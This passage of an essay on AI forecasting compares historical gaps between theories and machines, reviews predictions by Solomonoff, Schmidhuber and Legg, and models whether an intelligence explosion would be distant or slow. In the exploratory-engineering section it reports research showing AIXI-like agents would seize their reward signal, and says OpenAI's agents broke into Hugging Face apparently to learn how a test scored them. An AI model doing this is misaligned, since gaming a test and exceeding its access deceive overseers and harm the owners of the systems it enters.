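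Engineers had useful codes within a few years, but they came close to Shannon's limit only in 1993, when Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes. In a turbo decoder, two simple decoders exchange estimates of every bit and revise them over several rounds. Robert Gallager had described codes with a similar kind of decoding in 1960, but they needed more computing power than was available at the time, and most researchers ignored them for three decades. The 45-year delay was therefore due partly to the search for a feasible algorithm and partly to the wait for hardware that could run it.

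Of these cases, Shannon's is the most like AIXI. Both theories define the best possible performance and leave exhaustive search as the obvious way to reach it. But communications engineers could measure how far each new code was from Shannon's limit, while AI researchers can't measure how far a system is from AIXI.

A commenter on *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* gives an example from machine learning. In 1968 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a theory of when success on training examples will carry over to new ones. Support vector machines, a practical method that draws on this theory, arrived only in the 1990s. The commenter thinks the missing insight was that such a method can stay simple however many features the data have, because only a few examples near the boundary between two categories determine the result.

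Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm is an explicit procedure for splitting large numbers into their prime factors, which would break much of today's encryption. The obstacle is hardware, because qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, make so many errors that engineers have to combine several physical qubits into one more reliable "logical" qubit. In November 2026, Perlin, He and colleagues reported in *Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms* that they had run two small algorithms on logical qubits. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026*, the largest run used 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones and did not establish that the whole computation was fault-tolerant.

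That is far from enough to break encryption, but estimates of how many qubits it would take have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that cracking a standard 2,048-bit key would take 20 million qubits. Ivezic's *Alice & Bob* (2026) reports that the company Alice & Bob now puts the figure at 22,593 qubits of a special type running for three days. The two designs aren't directly comparable, and nobody has built the machine that the lower estimate assumes. Naru News' *What is a quantum computer* (2026) confirms that, as of November 2026, no quantum computer was big enough to break today's encryption, so the wait has lasted 32 years so far.

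Fusion has taken longer still. Hans Bethe explained in 1939 which nuclear reactions power the stars. American scientists set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but a power station must hold the hot gas in place and produce more energy than it uses. In 1955 John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the gas must be, and for how long. In December 2022 an American laboratory fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules out, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity, 87 years after Bethe's explanation.

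### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of the best possible heat engine in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson established modern thermodynamics around 1850. By then engineers had spent more than a century improving the engine by experiment. James Watt, for example, noticed that Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam on reheating the cylinder after every stroke. He added a separate chamber to condense the steam, which cut fuel use by more than half.

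Carnot's theory was still useful afterwards. It shows that no engine can turn a larger share of heat into work than

```
1 − (temperature of the cold side) / (temperature of the hot side)
```

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Engineers could see that hotter steam would raise it, and Rudolf Diesel worked from the theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

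Hutter, Legg and their co-authors compared universal AI to thermodynamics. If the comparison is right, a theory of general intelligence may help people understand and improve machines they built without it, but its publication date is weak evidence of when those machines will arrive.

### Why some intervals were short

| Theory | Machine | Interval | What filled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1938 | Reactor, 1942 | 4 years | Measuring neutrons, purifying graphite |
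| Universal machine, 1936 | Stored-program computer, 1948 | 12 years | Electronic memory |
| Shannon's coding theorem, 1948 | Turbo codes, 1993 | 45 years | A feasible way to decode |
| Shor's algorithm, 1994 | None large enough | 32 years so far | Errors in qubits |
| Fusion in stars, 1939 | No power station | 87 years so far | Confining the hot gas |
| Theory of heat engines, 1824 | Steam engine, 1712 | The machine came 112 years earlier | Trial and measurement |

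Theories became machines quickly when people knew a mechanism and could make its parts, or nearly could. Fermi's team needed purer graphite, which manufacturers already knew roughly how to produce. Shannon's theorem came without a practical mechanism, and although Shor's algorithm has one, its parts are not yet reliable enough. Money also helped Fermi, who had a wartime government behind him, but it would have been less useful to Szilard in 1933, when nobody knew about fission.

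AIXI does badly by this standard. The parts are ordinary computers, which are plentiful. But the only complete mechanism that came with the theory, AIXItl, would take trillions of years to do anything interesting. As with Shannon's theorem, somebody had to find a different procedure.

A working example in nature is also of limited help to engineers. The Sun shows that fusion works, but its own gravity holds it together, and engineers cannot copy that. The brain is more encouraging because it is small and runs at body temperature on very little power.

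A forecaster can't use these cases to estimate how likely a theory is to produce a machine within ten years. Of the five theories in the table that came before a machine, only one led to a machine that quickly (20%). Excluding the two that still have no machine raises the rate to one in three. Moving the computer's starting date back to Babbage would lengthen its delay from 12 years to a century.

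Selection bias is an even bigger problem, because people remember the theories that led to machines. Suppose that out of 100 theories, 20 eventually lead to machines, 10 of them within a decade. A historian who knows only those 20 would estimate a 50% chance that a theory leads to a machine within a decade, when the true figure is 10%. A proper base rate would require a list of every comparable theory from some period, whether or not it led to a machine.

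### Exploratory engineering

Some researchers study machines that nobody can build yet, but don't try to forecast when they will arrive. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, call this "exploratory engineering", Eric Drexler's term for working out what the known laws of physics allow, regardless of what tools exist. Their examples include the study of spaceflight before Sputnik, Turing's analysis of computers and algorithms for future quantum computers. They also cite Richard Feynman, who pointed out in 1959 that physics allows an encyclopaedia to fit on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

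The 48-year gap between those two dates depends on which achievement is counted. Tom Newman, a Stanford student, wrote a page of a Dickens novel at Feynman's scale in 1985, which would make the gap 26 years. The list also leaves out failures. Drexler's own best-known proposal, a factory that assembles products molecule by molecule, dates from the 1980s, and nobody has built one.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard study how finite versions of AIXI would behave, because no physical machine could run AIXI itself. They make no claim about dates and concede that such models may never lead to useful designs. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would seize control of their own reward signal. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare this to laboratory rats in the 1950s that kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuitry and stopped eating. Also in 2011,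 Daniel Dewey showed that AIXI-like agents would generally find and alter whatever part of their surroundings produced the reward.

Agents have since done something similar. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a test calculated their scores. The theory had pointed to this kind of problem fifteen years earlier, but it did not indicate when a machine capable of such behavior would exist.

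### Solomonoff's milestones

The people who worked on the theory gave dates. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out a series of milestones and called a general theory of problem solving the "most critical bottleneck". He thought finding one could take from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Five or ten years after that, there might be machines that could improve themselves and machines that could read almost any English text. A machine with near-human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science would take "only a few years more".

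If "a few" means three, the more likely dates for that last machine run from 1995 to 2023. Solomonoff also estimated that hardware as powerful as a brain cost about $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years, so he expected it to be affordable by about 2005 and saw the missing theory as the obstacle.

AIXI appeared in 2000, well within Solomonoff's range, but it doesn't meet his requirements for the theory. He wanted the theory to include ways of implementing it on existing computers, or designs for new ones, and AIXI has no practical way of doing either. If AIXI did count, the near-human machine would have been due between 2008 and 2013, and it didn't come. Solomonoff didn't count his own method of prediction either, although it was already twenty years old when he made the forecast.

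The milestones also came in a different order. Language models learned to read almost any English text without a general theory of problem solving. By November 2026, as VentureBeat reported, AI systems had helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so AI has also reached the near-human level in mathematics. Solomonoff had allowed that something "superficially like" his near-human machine might appear without a theory. He was thinking of large collections of expert systems (programs that apply rules written by people), which he expected to run into serious limits. He was right that a machine would have to learn English because programming all its nuances by hand was too hard. His dates have held up fairly well, but he was wrong about the bottleneck.

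### Schmidhuber's hardware forecast

Schmidhuber based the forecast in his 2006 survey mainly on hardware. He expected computers to keep getting about 1,000 times faster per decade. He predicted that by about 2020 many computers would have substantially more raw power than a human brain, and that the supercomputers of 2031 would have the power of 10,000 brains. He was convinced that software would keep up, and that by 2031 fairly general problem-solvers would outperform most people in many commercially important fields.

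He was less sure about what would follow. He asked whether practical Gödel machines might set off runaway self-improvement by about 2030, and he described a pattern in which the gaps between great historical events keep halving and shrink to nothing around 2040. He told readers to be skeptical of this because he was born in 1963, could not expect to live long past 2040, and might be finding the pattern he wanted.

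The forecast for 2031 already looks good, although its main premise, about how fast computing power per dollar would grow, was wrong. At the recent rate of about 1.5 times a year, computing power per dollar grows about 3,300-fold in twenty years, compared with a millionfold at Schmidhuber's rate. Companies made up much of the difference by spending more on computing.

His hopes for the theory have fared worse. He expected the theoretical and practical strands of AI to converge, and in 2011 and 2012 he still thought this might happen soon. But agents derived directly from AIXI still play small games, and the systems closest to the general problem-solvers he described came from other work.

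### What Legg's forecast rested on

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (December 2009), Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, 2028 as the average, and a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI, so readers could easily mistake this forecast for a prediction from the theory.

Legg's post, which never mentions AIXI, starts with a graph of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years. He concluded that computing power would probably no longer be the obstacle, and wrote that the "main question" was whether people could find the right algorithms. He was encouraged by neuroscientists' finding that the brain uses a kind of reinforcement learning that AI researchers already knew. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (an early kind of deep neural network) or similar methods would be able to do the job of the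 brain's cortex.

He also wrote in the post that 2025 had been his prediction for ten years. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he dated the prediction to about 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Either way, it came before his doctorate with Hutter, which he began in 2003, according to TIME.

Legg told Patel that he had expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could exploit this growth would become more and more valuable, so somebody would probably find some. In the 2020s, developers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he thought this would eventually lead to general intelligence. In the same interview he linked AIXI to language models, arguing that once you have an excellent predictor, you need to add only search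 and a reward signal to make an agent. This argument is about what remains to be done, and he didn't use it to derive the date.

Two of his shorter-term predictions came true about two years late. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations a second by 2020, and one did in 2022. In 2011 he predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. The closest match was Gato, which DeepMind announced in 2022. It played games, described pictures, chatted and controlled a robot arm, but it couldn't hear.

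Legg was less consistent about how late human-level AI might come. In a comment below the 2009 post, Carl Shulman objected that a 90% range of 18 years was hard to justify when other well-informed people disagreed. Two years later Legg described his forecast as a log-normal curve, a lopsided bell curve with a long late tail. With his average and most likely year, that curve reaches 50% around the start of 2027 and 90% around 2036. But in a 2011 interview he gave 2028 for 50% and 2050 for 90%, putting the 90% date 14 years later than the curve does.

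### The sceptics of 2011

That interview was part of *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, which Kruel ran by email from 2011 to 2013. He asked researchers when they expected human-level AI and how dangerous it would be. Many gave later dates than Legg or refused to give any. David Plaisted, a computer scientist, had no idea how long it would take, but observed that it always seemed to take longer than people expected. Peter Bentley of University College London wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog. An anonymous expert quoted in the interview with Schmidhuber thought people who worried about a "Singularity" were naive about the nature of human intelligence.

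Others gave numbers. Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, used his own standard, a machine that does about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. The commenter who brought up support vector machines, and had estimated that three to seven "fundamental innovations" were still missing, also answered. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) asked people at an Oxford conference a similar question and received 35 replies.

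| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Oxford conference, median reply | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Commenter | 2050 | 2150 | after 2300 |

The commenter also named some milestones and misjudged two of them. In 2011, a program that could generate pictures of Manhattan realistic enough to fool people seemed "impossibly distant" to the commenter, but image generators could do it about twelve years later. The commenter also expected human-level AI within five years of a program beating a chess master without having been designed for chess. DeepMind's MuZero learned chess in 2019 without knowing the rules and played far better than any master, but human-level AI did not follow by 2024.

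### The position in December 2026

None of these forecasts has come true yet, if the standard is matching the median person at most cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects human-level AI in two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Legg has kept to his date, by which he means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expects an agent that covers the whole range of human thought, including devising new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

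Legg gave at least five times as much probability as Nilsson to such a machine arriving by 2028, so his forecast will look better if one arrives that year. If it takes until 2050, Nilsson's forecast and the median reply at Oxford will look better. Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. Heads of AI companies had mostly expected slightly too much.

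A forecast can also look accurate by luck, because if people predict in every decade that AI is about 20 years away, somebody will eventually be right. I. J. Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half (Open Philanthropy, 2016). The late end of his range was 1989. Forecasts like his have always been common among enthusiasts. Figures in AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* show that 54% of predictions by researchers working on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

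Legg deserves more credit than that because we can check his reasons separately from the date he predicted. Data and spending on computing did grow enormously, developers found algorithms that kept improving with both, and by the 2020s they were training models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He didn't foresee the transformer, but his argument didn't depend on predicting it.

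## Whether the gap makes an intelligence explosion distant or slow

An intelligence explosion wouldn't need a machine that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks. It would need AI systems that can do most of the work of improving AI, and these might arrive earlier or later than the agent Legg predicted. The gap between theory and machine could delay the first such systems, which would make the explosion distant. It could also hold up every improvement they make, which would make the explosion slow. Neither implies the other:

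| | Slow once it starts | Fast once it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Starts by 2030 | AI systems take over AI research, but each new generation needs larger data centres that take years to build | AI systems take over AI research and find better software for existing computers, so a decade's progress takes a year |
| Starts after 2080 | Researchers find a missing algorithm in 2080, but each improvement needs years of physical experiments | Researchers find a missing algorithm in 2080, and it runs at once on millions of computers far faster than today's |

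To argue that an intelligence explosion is distant, a sceptic has to identify work that people must finish before AI can do AI research, while arguing that it would be slow requires identifying work that must be repeated for every improvement. A sceptic could prove that the first self-improving machine is a century away without showing how quickly it would improve in the year after it was built.

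### The case for a distant explosion, in 2012 and now

A sceptic in 2012 had good evidence, and it seemed reasonable to expect an intelligence explosion late in the century, if at all. The only complete theory of a general agent was incomputable, and the best agent built from it had needed five million cycles to learn a three-card poker game. Before an explosion could begin, somebody would have had to turn that agent into one that could do AI research. That would have required a much faster algorithm, data it could use, somewhere for it to practise and a great deal of engineering.

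The poor performance of AIXI's approximations was sound evidence that one route to a working machine was long, but developers took another. The sceptic also needed a reason to think that every other route was about as long, and this evidence didn't provide one.

Current systems have done things that would have looked very remote in 2012. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about when the equations of fluid flow break down, and a search of the Linux operating system that found nearly a thousand security flaws and drafted the repairs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% on a test of reproducing research results in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure.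 A later METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough for human-level AI, and they name continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so it can use what it reads during a task but doesn't improve at a job over months as an employee does. A year-long project produces more records than a model can process at once. Models also struggle to make reliable decisions when each step changes the situation for the next.

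These weaknesses would hinder an AI accountant more than an AI that does AI research. A company that develops models can train the next one on records of the last one's work, which is a crude substitute for learning on the job. Genewein and colleagues expect developers to deal with such problems by extending current methods, though they can't rule out that one of the problems is fundamental.

### How much AI research AI already does

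The most direct evidence about distance comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers hand to them without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
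|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also depend on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to delegate.

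People still supply most of the judgement. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), found that high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output, and that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers complained about "AI slop" and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

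Agents could do a lot of work without making progress much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure their effect on progress, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, in which case AI alone would have made improvement about 1.7 times as fast.

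This number is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI agents doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI agents were doing very little research. Developers were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning around that time.

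Even if AI has nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, that isn't yet an explosion. A good tool can double the speed of research once, and progress then continues at the new pace. In an explosion, the pace keeps rising because each improvement helps produce the next. Still, getting from today's agents to ones that could start this process no longer looks like a century of work, and we can infer very little from AIXI's incomputability about how long it will take.

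### What each round of improvement needs

The gap is a better reason to expect a slow intelligence explosion than a distant one. Even if AI systems could do all the thinking in AI research, developers would still need data, experiments, chips and engineering to produce each new generation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model needs four months of programming, three months of experiments, three months of training and two months of testing. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the total falls from 12 months to 8.4. If AI makes it a thousand times faster, the total is still slightly over eight months. Faster programming alone can't make the whole process more than 1.5 times as fast.

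*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several inputs that might run short in this way, including human labour for the parts of research that AI can't do, and computing power for running experiments, running the AI researchers, and training the next model. Human text is also in short supply, though developers can partly make up for this by generating and checking new material. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly improvements can build on each other.

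OpenAI's researchers expect something similar. In their September report, they write that the hardest tasks to automate will take up more and more of people's effort, and they call computing power "another gating factor". In a survey described by EconoTimes, the median researcher would have given up either 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. This suggests that losing 30% of its computing power would hurt a team about as much as losing 40% of its staff.

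Work that only people can do limits progress, however efficient AI becomes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes gains in efficiency, which get more AI work out of the same computer, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If people have to do 10% of the work at their usual speed, research can go at most ten times faster. If AI learns to do half of that work, the limit rises to twenty times, but an intelligence explosion needs people's share to keep shrinking.

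My invented twelve months would not stay fixed, of course.

Researchers who think faster can pick better experiments, try ideas on smaller models first and find ways to train with less computing. The argument that an intelligence explosion would be slow therefore depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of other inputs. A growth model can express this more exactly.

### Growth models from Solomonoff onwards

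Solomonoff wrote down such a model in his 1985 paper on the time scale of AI. In simplified form, it has two equations:

```
growth rate of E       =  a · N
yearly increase in N   =  R · E
```

E is the computing power a dollar buys, and N is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people. R is the money spent on machine researchers each year, and a is a constant. A larger community makes computing cheaper faster, and cheaper computing buys more machine researchers. Once machines make up most of the community, the yearly increase in N is roughly proportional to N², so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Solomonoff called the end of this process the "infinity point".

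His model leaves out the two things that sceptics care about most. Ideas never get harder to find in it, and researchers never have to wait for an experiment. Adding both gives:

```
growth rate of A  =  L^a · C^b / A^β
```

A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a given computer can do with it. L is the amount of AI labour, and C is the computing power for experiments. The exponents a and b show how much labour and computing power each contribute, and β shows how quickly further progress gets harder. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses the same equation from growth economics, but without the separate term for computing power.

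Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of computers stays the same. Better software then means proportionally more AI labour, so L grows in step with A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−β). Progress accelerates if a is greater than β, and slows down if a is smaller. The table shows one example of each, with β set to 0.4 and a first doubling that takes a year:

| | a = 0.6 | a = 0.2 |
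|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after each doubling | rises 15% | falls 13% |
| Second doubling takes | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling takes | 3.4 months | 42 months |
| All ten doublings take | 5.8 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better in both columns. If a is 0.6, the model reaches infinity after 7.7 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* reports that researchers who argue that an explosion is possible treat this as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

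Nobody knows *a* well enough to say which column is right. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that overall progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast, which makes *a* 0.43. Anthropic had suggested that doubling progress would take a speedup about ten times as large as the one it observed. If that means about 40 times, *a* is 0.19. With β at 0.4, the first value of *a* gives a slight acceleration and the second a slowdown.

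Both figures are for researchers who work faster. Extra copies probably help less, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, doubted that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 people do in ten. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is mainly about the same kind of limit.

### Whether thinking can replace computing power

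Researchers have tried to estimate the balance from history. If progress has been steady, growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. So if software improved faster than research effort grew, a must be greater than β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that this was probably the case, and concludes that AI could improve dramatically within months without new chips.

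But the computing power available for experiments was also growing all that time. Suppose that software became three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers doubled. If researchers account for all of that gain, a is 1.6 times β, and automated research would accelerate. If computing power for experiments also grew fourfold a year and contributed as much as labour, so that b equals a, then a is only about half of β, and automated research would slow down.

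Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. They express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows what happens to research output if AI labour grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same, assuming that both start out equally important:

| σ | Research output grows |
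|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | not at all |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

The growth model above multiplies L^a by C^b, which amounts to a σ of 1. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so self-improvement could accelerate without more chips. Their alternative model accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments on the largest models. There σ is about zero, so better software would achieve little until somebody built more computers. They say the available data on computing power and wages are limited.

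The choice between the two models depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Many improvements show up in small models, which favours the baseline. But researchers limited to small experiments would have underrated the transformer. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so a purely software-driven explosion is doubtful but cannot be ruled out.

An explosion could also draw on other parts of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help each other, so that better software speeds up chip design and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research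 elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

The six years begin when software research is fully automated, so the result estimates the speed of progress after that point but not when it will arrive. Assuming full automation also leaves out the hardest part of the sceptic's case to answer, which is that the last few tasks that need people may delay everything else.

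Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the odds for three feedback loops separately. It gives a 50% chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The more likely loops are also slower, because a new chip factory takes years to build. An explosion that depends on new chips could therefore be quite likely and still take a long time.

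Thorstad (2024), a philosopher, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis relies on growth assumptions that lack enough support. He has a point, since treating β as a constant means assuming that progress gets harder at the same rate forever. If the easy improvements run out, β rises and the acceleration ends. But this could happen after ten doublings as easily as after two, and ten would already be an enormous change.

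### AI can do the engineering itself

People spent years engineering today's AI systems. Later generations may not take as long, because AI systems could do that engineering, and do it faster each time.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the reply with computer chips. Economists have estimated that keeping chips improving at the same rate takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If AI could do the research, a company could get 18 times as many researchers within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Effective computing power, which includes gains from both software and hardware, has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months.

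This answer is strong for engineering, some of which OpenAI's agents already do, but weaker for the rest of the gap. The 18-fold workforce would still need to run experiments, and the computers that run the researchers can't run the experiments at the same time. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that even very fast digital researchers have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments.

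### Why a late start could mean a faster course

Some forecasters predicted that human-level AI would follow soon after computers as powerful as the brain became cheap. Critics replied that software was the real obstacle. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) turned this argument around by asking what would follow if the critics were right.

If the software is easy to develop, the first human-level AI arrives as soon as the richest projects can afford the hardware. Running it takes most of their computing power, so an intelligence explosion can go only as fast as they add more. If the software is hard, computers keep improving while researchers look for the missing idea, and by the time they find it there is already enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts calls this surplus a "hardware overhang" in its article of that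 name.

If computing power per dollar keeps growing at its recent rate, a ten-year delay in the software would let the same budget run 58 copies instead of one, or one copy 58 times as fast if the work can be split up. Unused data can also build up during the delay, because a better algorithm could learn from recordings that earlier ones couldn't use. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

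A late start would not necessarily make an intelligence explosion fast, because its speed depends on why the start is late. If researchers lack one idea and everything else keeps improving, an overhang is likely. But if AI research is slow because experiments take years or because nobody can tell whether a system has improved, the same obstacles could also slow the explosion once it starts. Progress in chips could also stop before researchers find the missing idea, which would limit the overhang.

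There may be spare hardware even after an early start. A model does about three times as much calculation per token in training as in writing. If a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same computers could in principle write 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. If each AI worker writes a million tokens a day, that would be the output of 900,000 workers. The real number would be lower, since chips are less efficient at writing than at training and the company would need some of the computers for experiments, but the company will still be able to run many copies of the first AI that can do AI research.

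So far the 2020s look more like the early case than the late one. Companies have deployed AI as it improved and have used nearly all the computing power they could get, so there is no large stock of idle machines that a new algorithm could run on.

### A few insights or a great deal of content

The possible size of an overhang depends partly on what is missing. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*.

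Yudkowsky thought that a small team with a few deep insights might build an AI that improved itself from below human level to far above it within weeks or even hours. Like Deutsch, he pointed to how little separates humans from chimpanzees. Their brains share much the same design and had just a few million years to diverge, but only humans have been to the Moon. He inferred that a small change in design can make an enormous difference in ability.

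Hanson thought that capable minds depend mostly on content, meaning the huge stock of facts, methods and skills that people have built up, and that no single insight replaces this stock. He expected many organisations to add to it and trade what they had, so no team would suddenly get far ahead of the rest. He was sympathetic to Cyc, a project that had been writing down common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984.

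Yudkowsky was right that a fairly simple learning program could achieve a lot without hand-written knowledge, and Cyc never came close to what language models do. Hanson was right that such a program would be of little use without an enormous amount of content, and that several companies would stay close to each other in capability. Neither seems to have expected that a simple program would acquire that content by predicting text.

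Hanson's view implies a slow explosion only if machines also have to gather new content about as slowly as people do, but what one model learns can be passed to a million copies at once. If improvements come from many companies, that isn't much reason to expect a slow explosion either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share improvements, the whole industry can enter a self-amplifying phase even if none of them could do so alone.

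### AIXI as an upper limit

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter separated an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence and considered whether intelligence has an upper bound. No agent can have a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI, so an explosion of intelligence in this sense could only approach a fixed maximum.

A speed explosion has no such limit in the theory, though physics imposes one. Hutter imagined digital minds running faster and faster in a virtual world. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, these minds might notice only that the outside world was slowing down. To a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one, a month-long laboratory experiment would seem to take 83 years, so it would have even more reason than people do to regard experiments as the bottleneck.

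The upper limit doesn't make an explosion slow or small. Chess has an upper limit, perfect play, and computers still went far beyond the best human players. In tic-tac-toe, most adults already play perfectly, so a faster computer can't beat them. Nobody knows which game the world is more like, because nobody knows where people are on the Legg-Hutter scale, though it would be surprising if they were near the top.

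The slowness of approaching AIXI by brute force is no guide to the systems developers actually build, because they gave up on that route long ago. If machines had to take it, the theory could support the case for a slow intelligence explosion, since even if computing power grew tenfold every year, the programs that AIXItl can handle would lengthen by only about three bits a year.

### Which costs come back

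Some parts of the gap between a theory and a working machine take a lot of work to close the first time and almost none afterwards, but developers have to close other parts again whenever they build a better system.

| Part of the gap | Paid once | Returns with each round |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Finding a feasible way to learn | Large experiments and training the next model |
| Data | Collecting existing human writing | Producing and checking harder material |
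| Environment | Building simulators that later models can reuse | Harder tests, and physical experiments in real time |
| Engineering | Teaching a model a skill that its copies keep | Designing and repairing each new system |

Finding a feasible way to learn looked hopeless from AIXI's equation. It belongs in the middle column because once one team has published a method like the transformer, nobody has to find it again. Another missing idea, for example in continual learning, could delay the start of an explosion by years, but it would not slow the rounds of improvement that followed.

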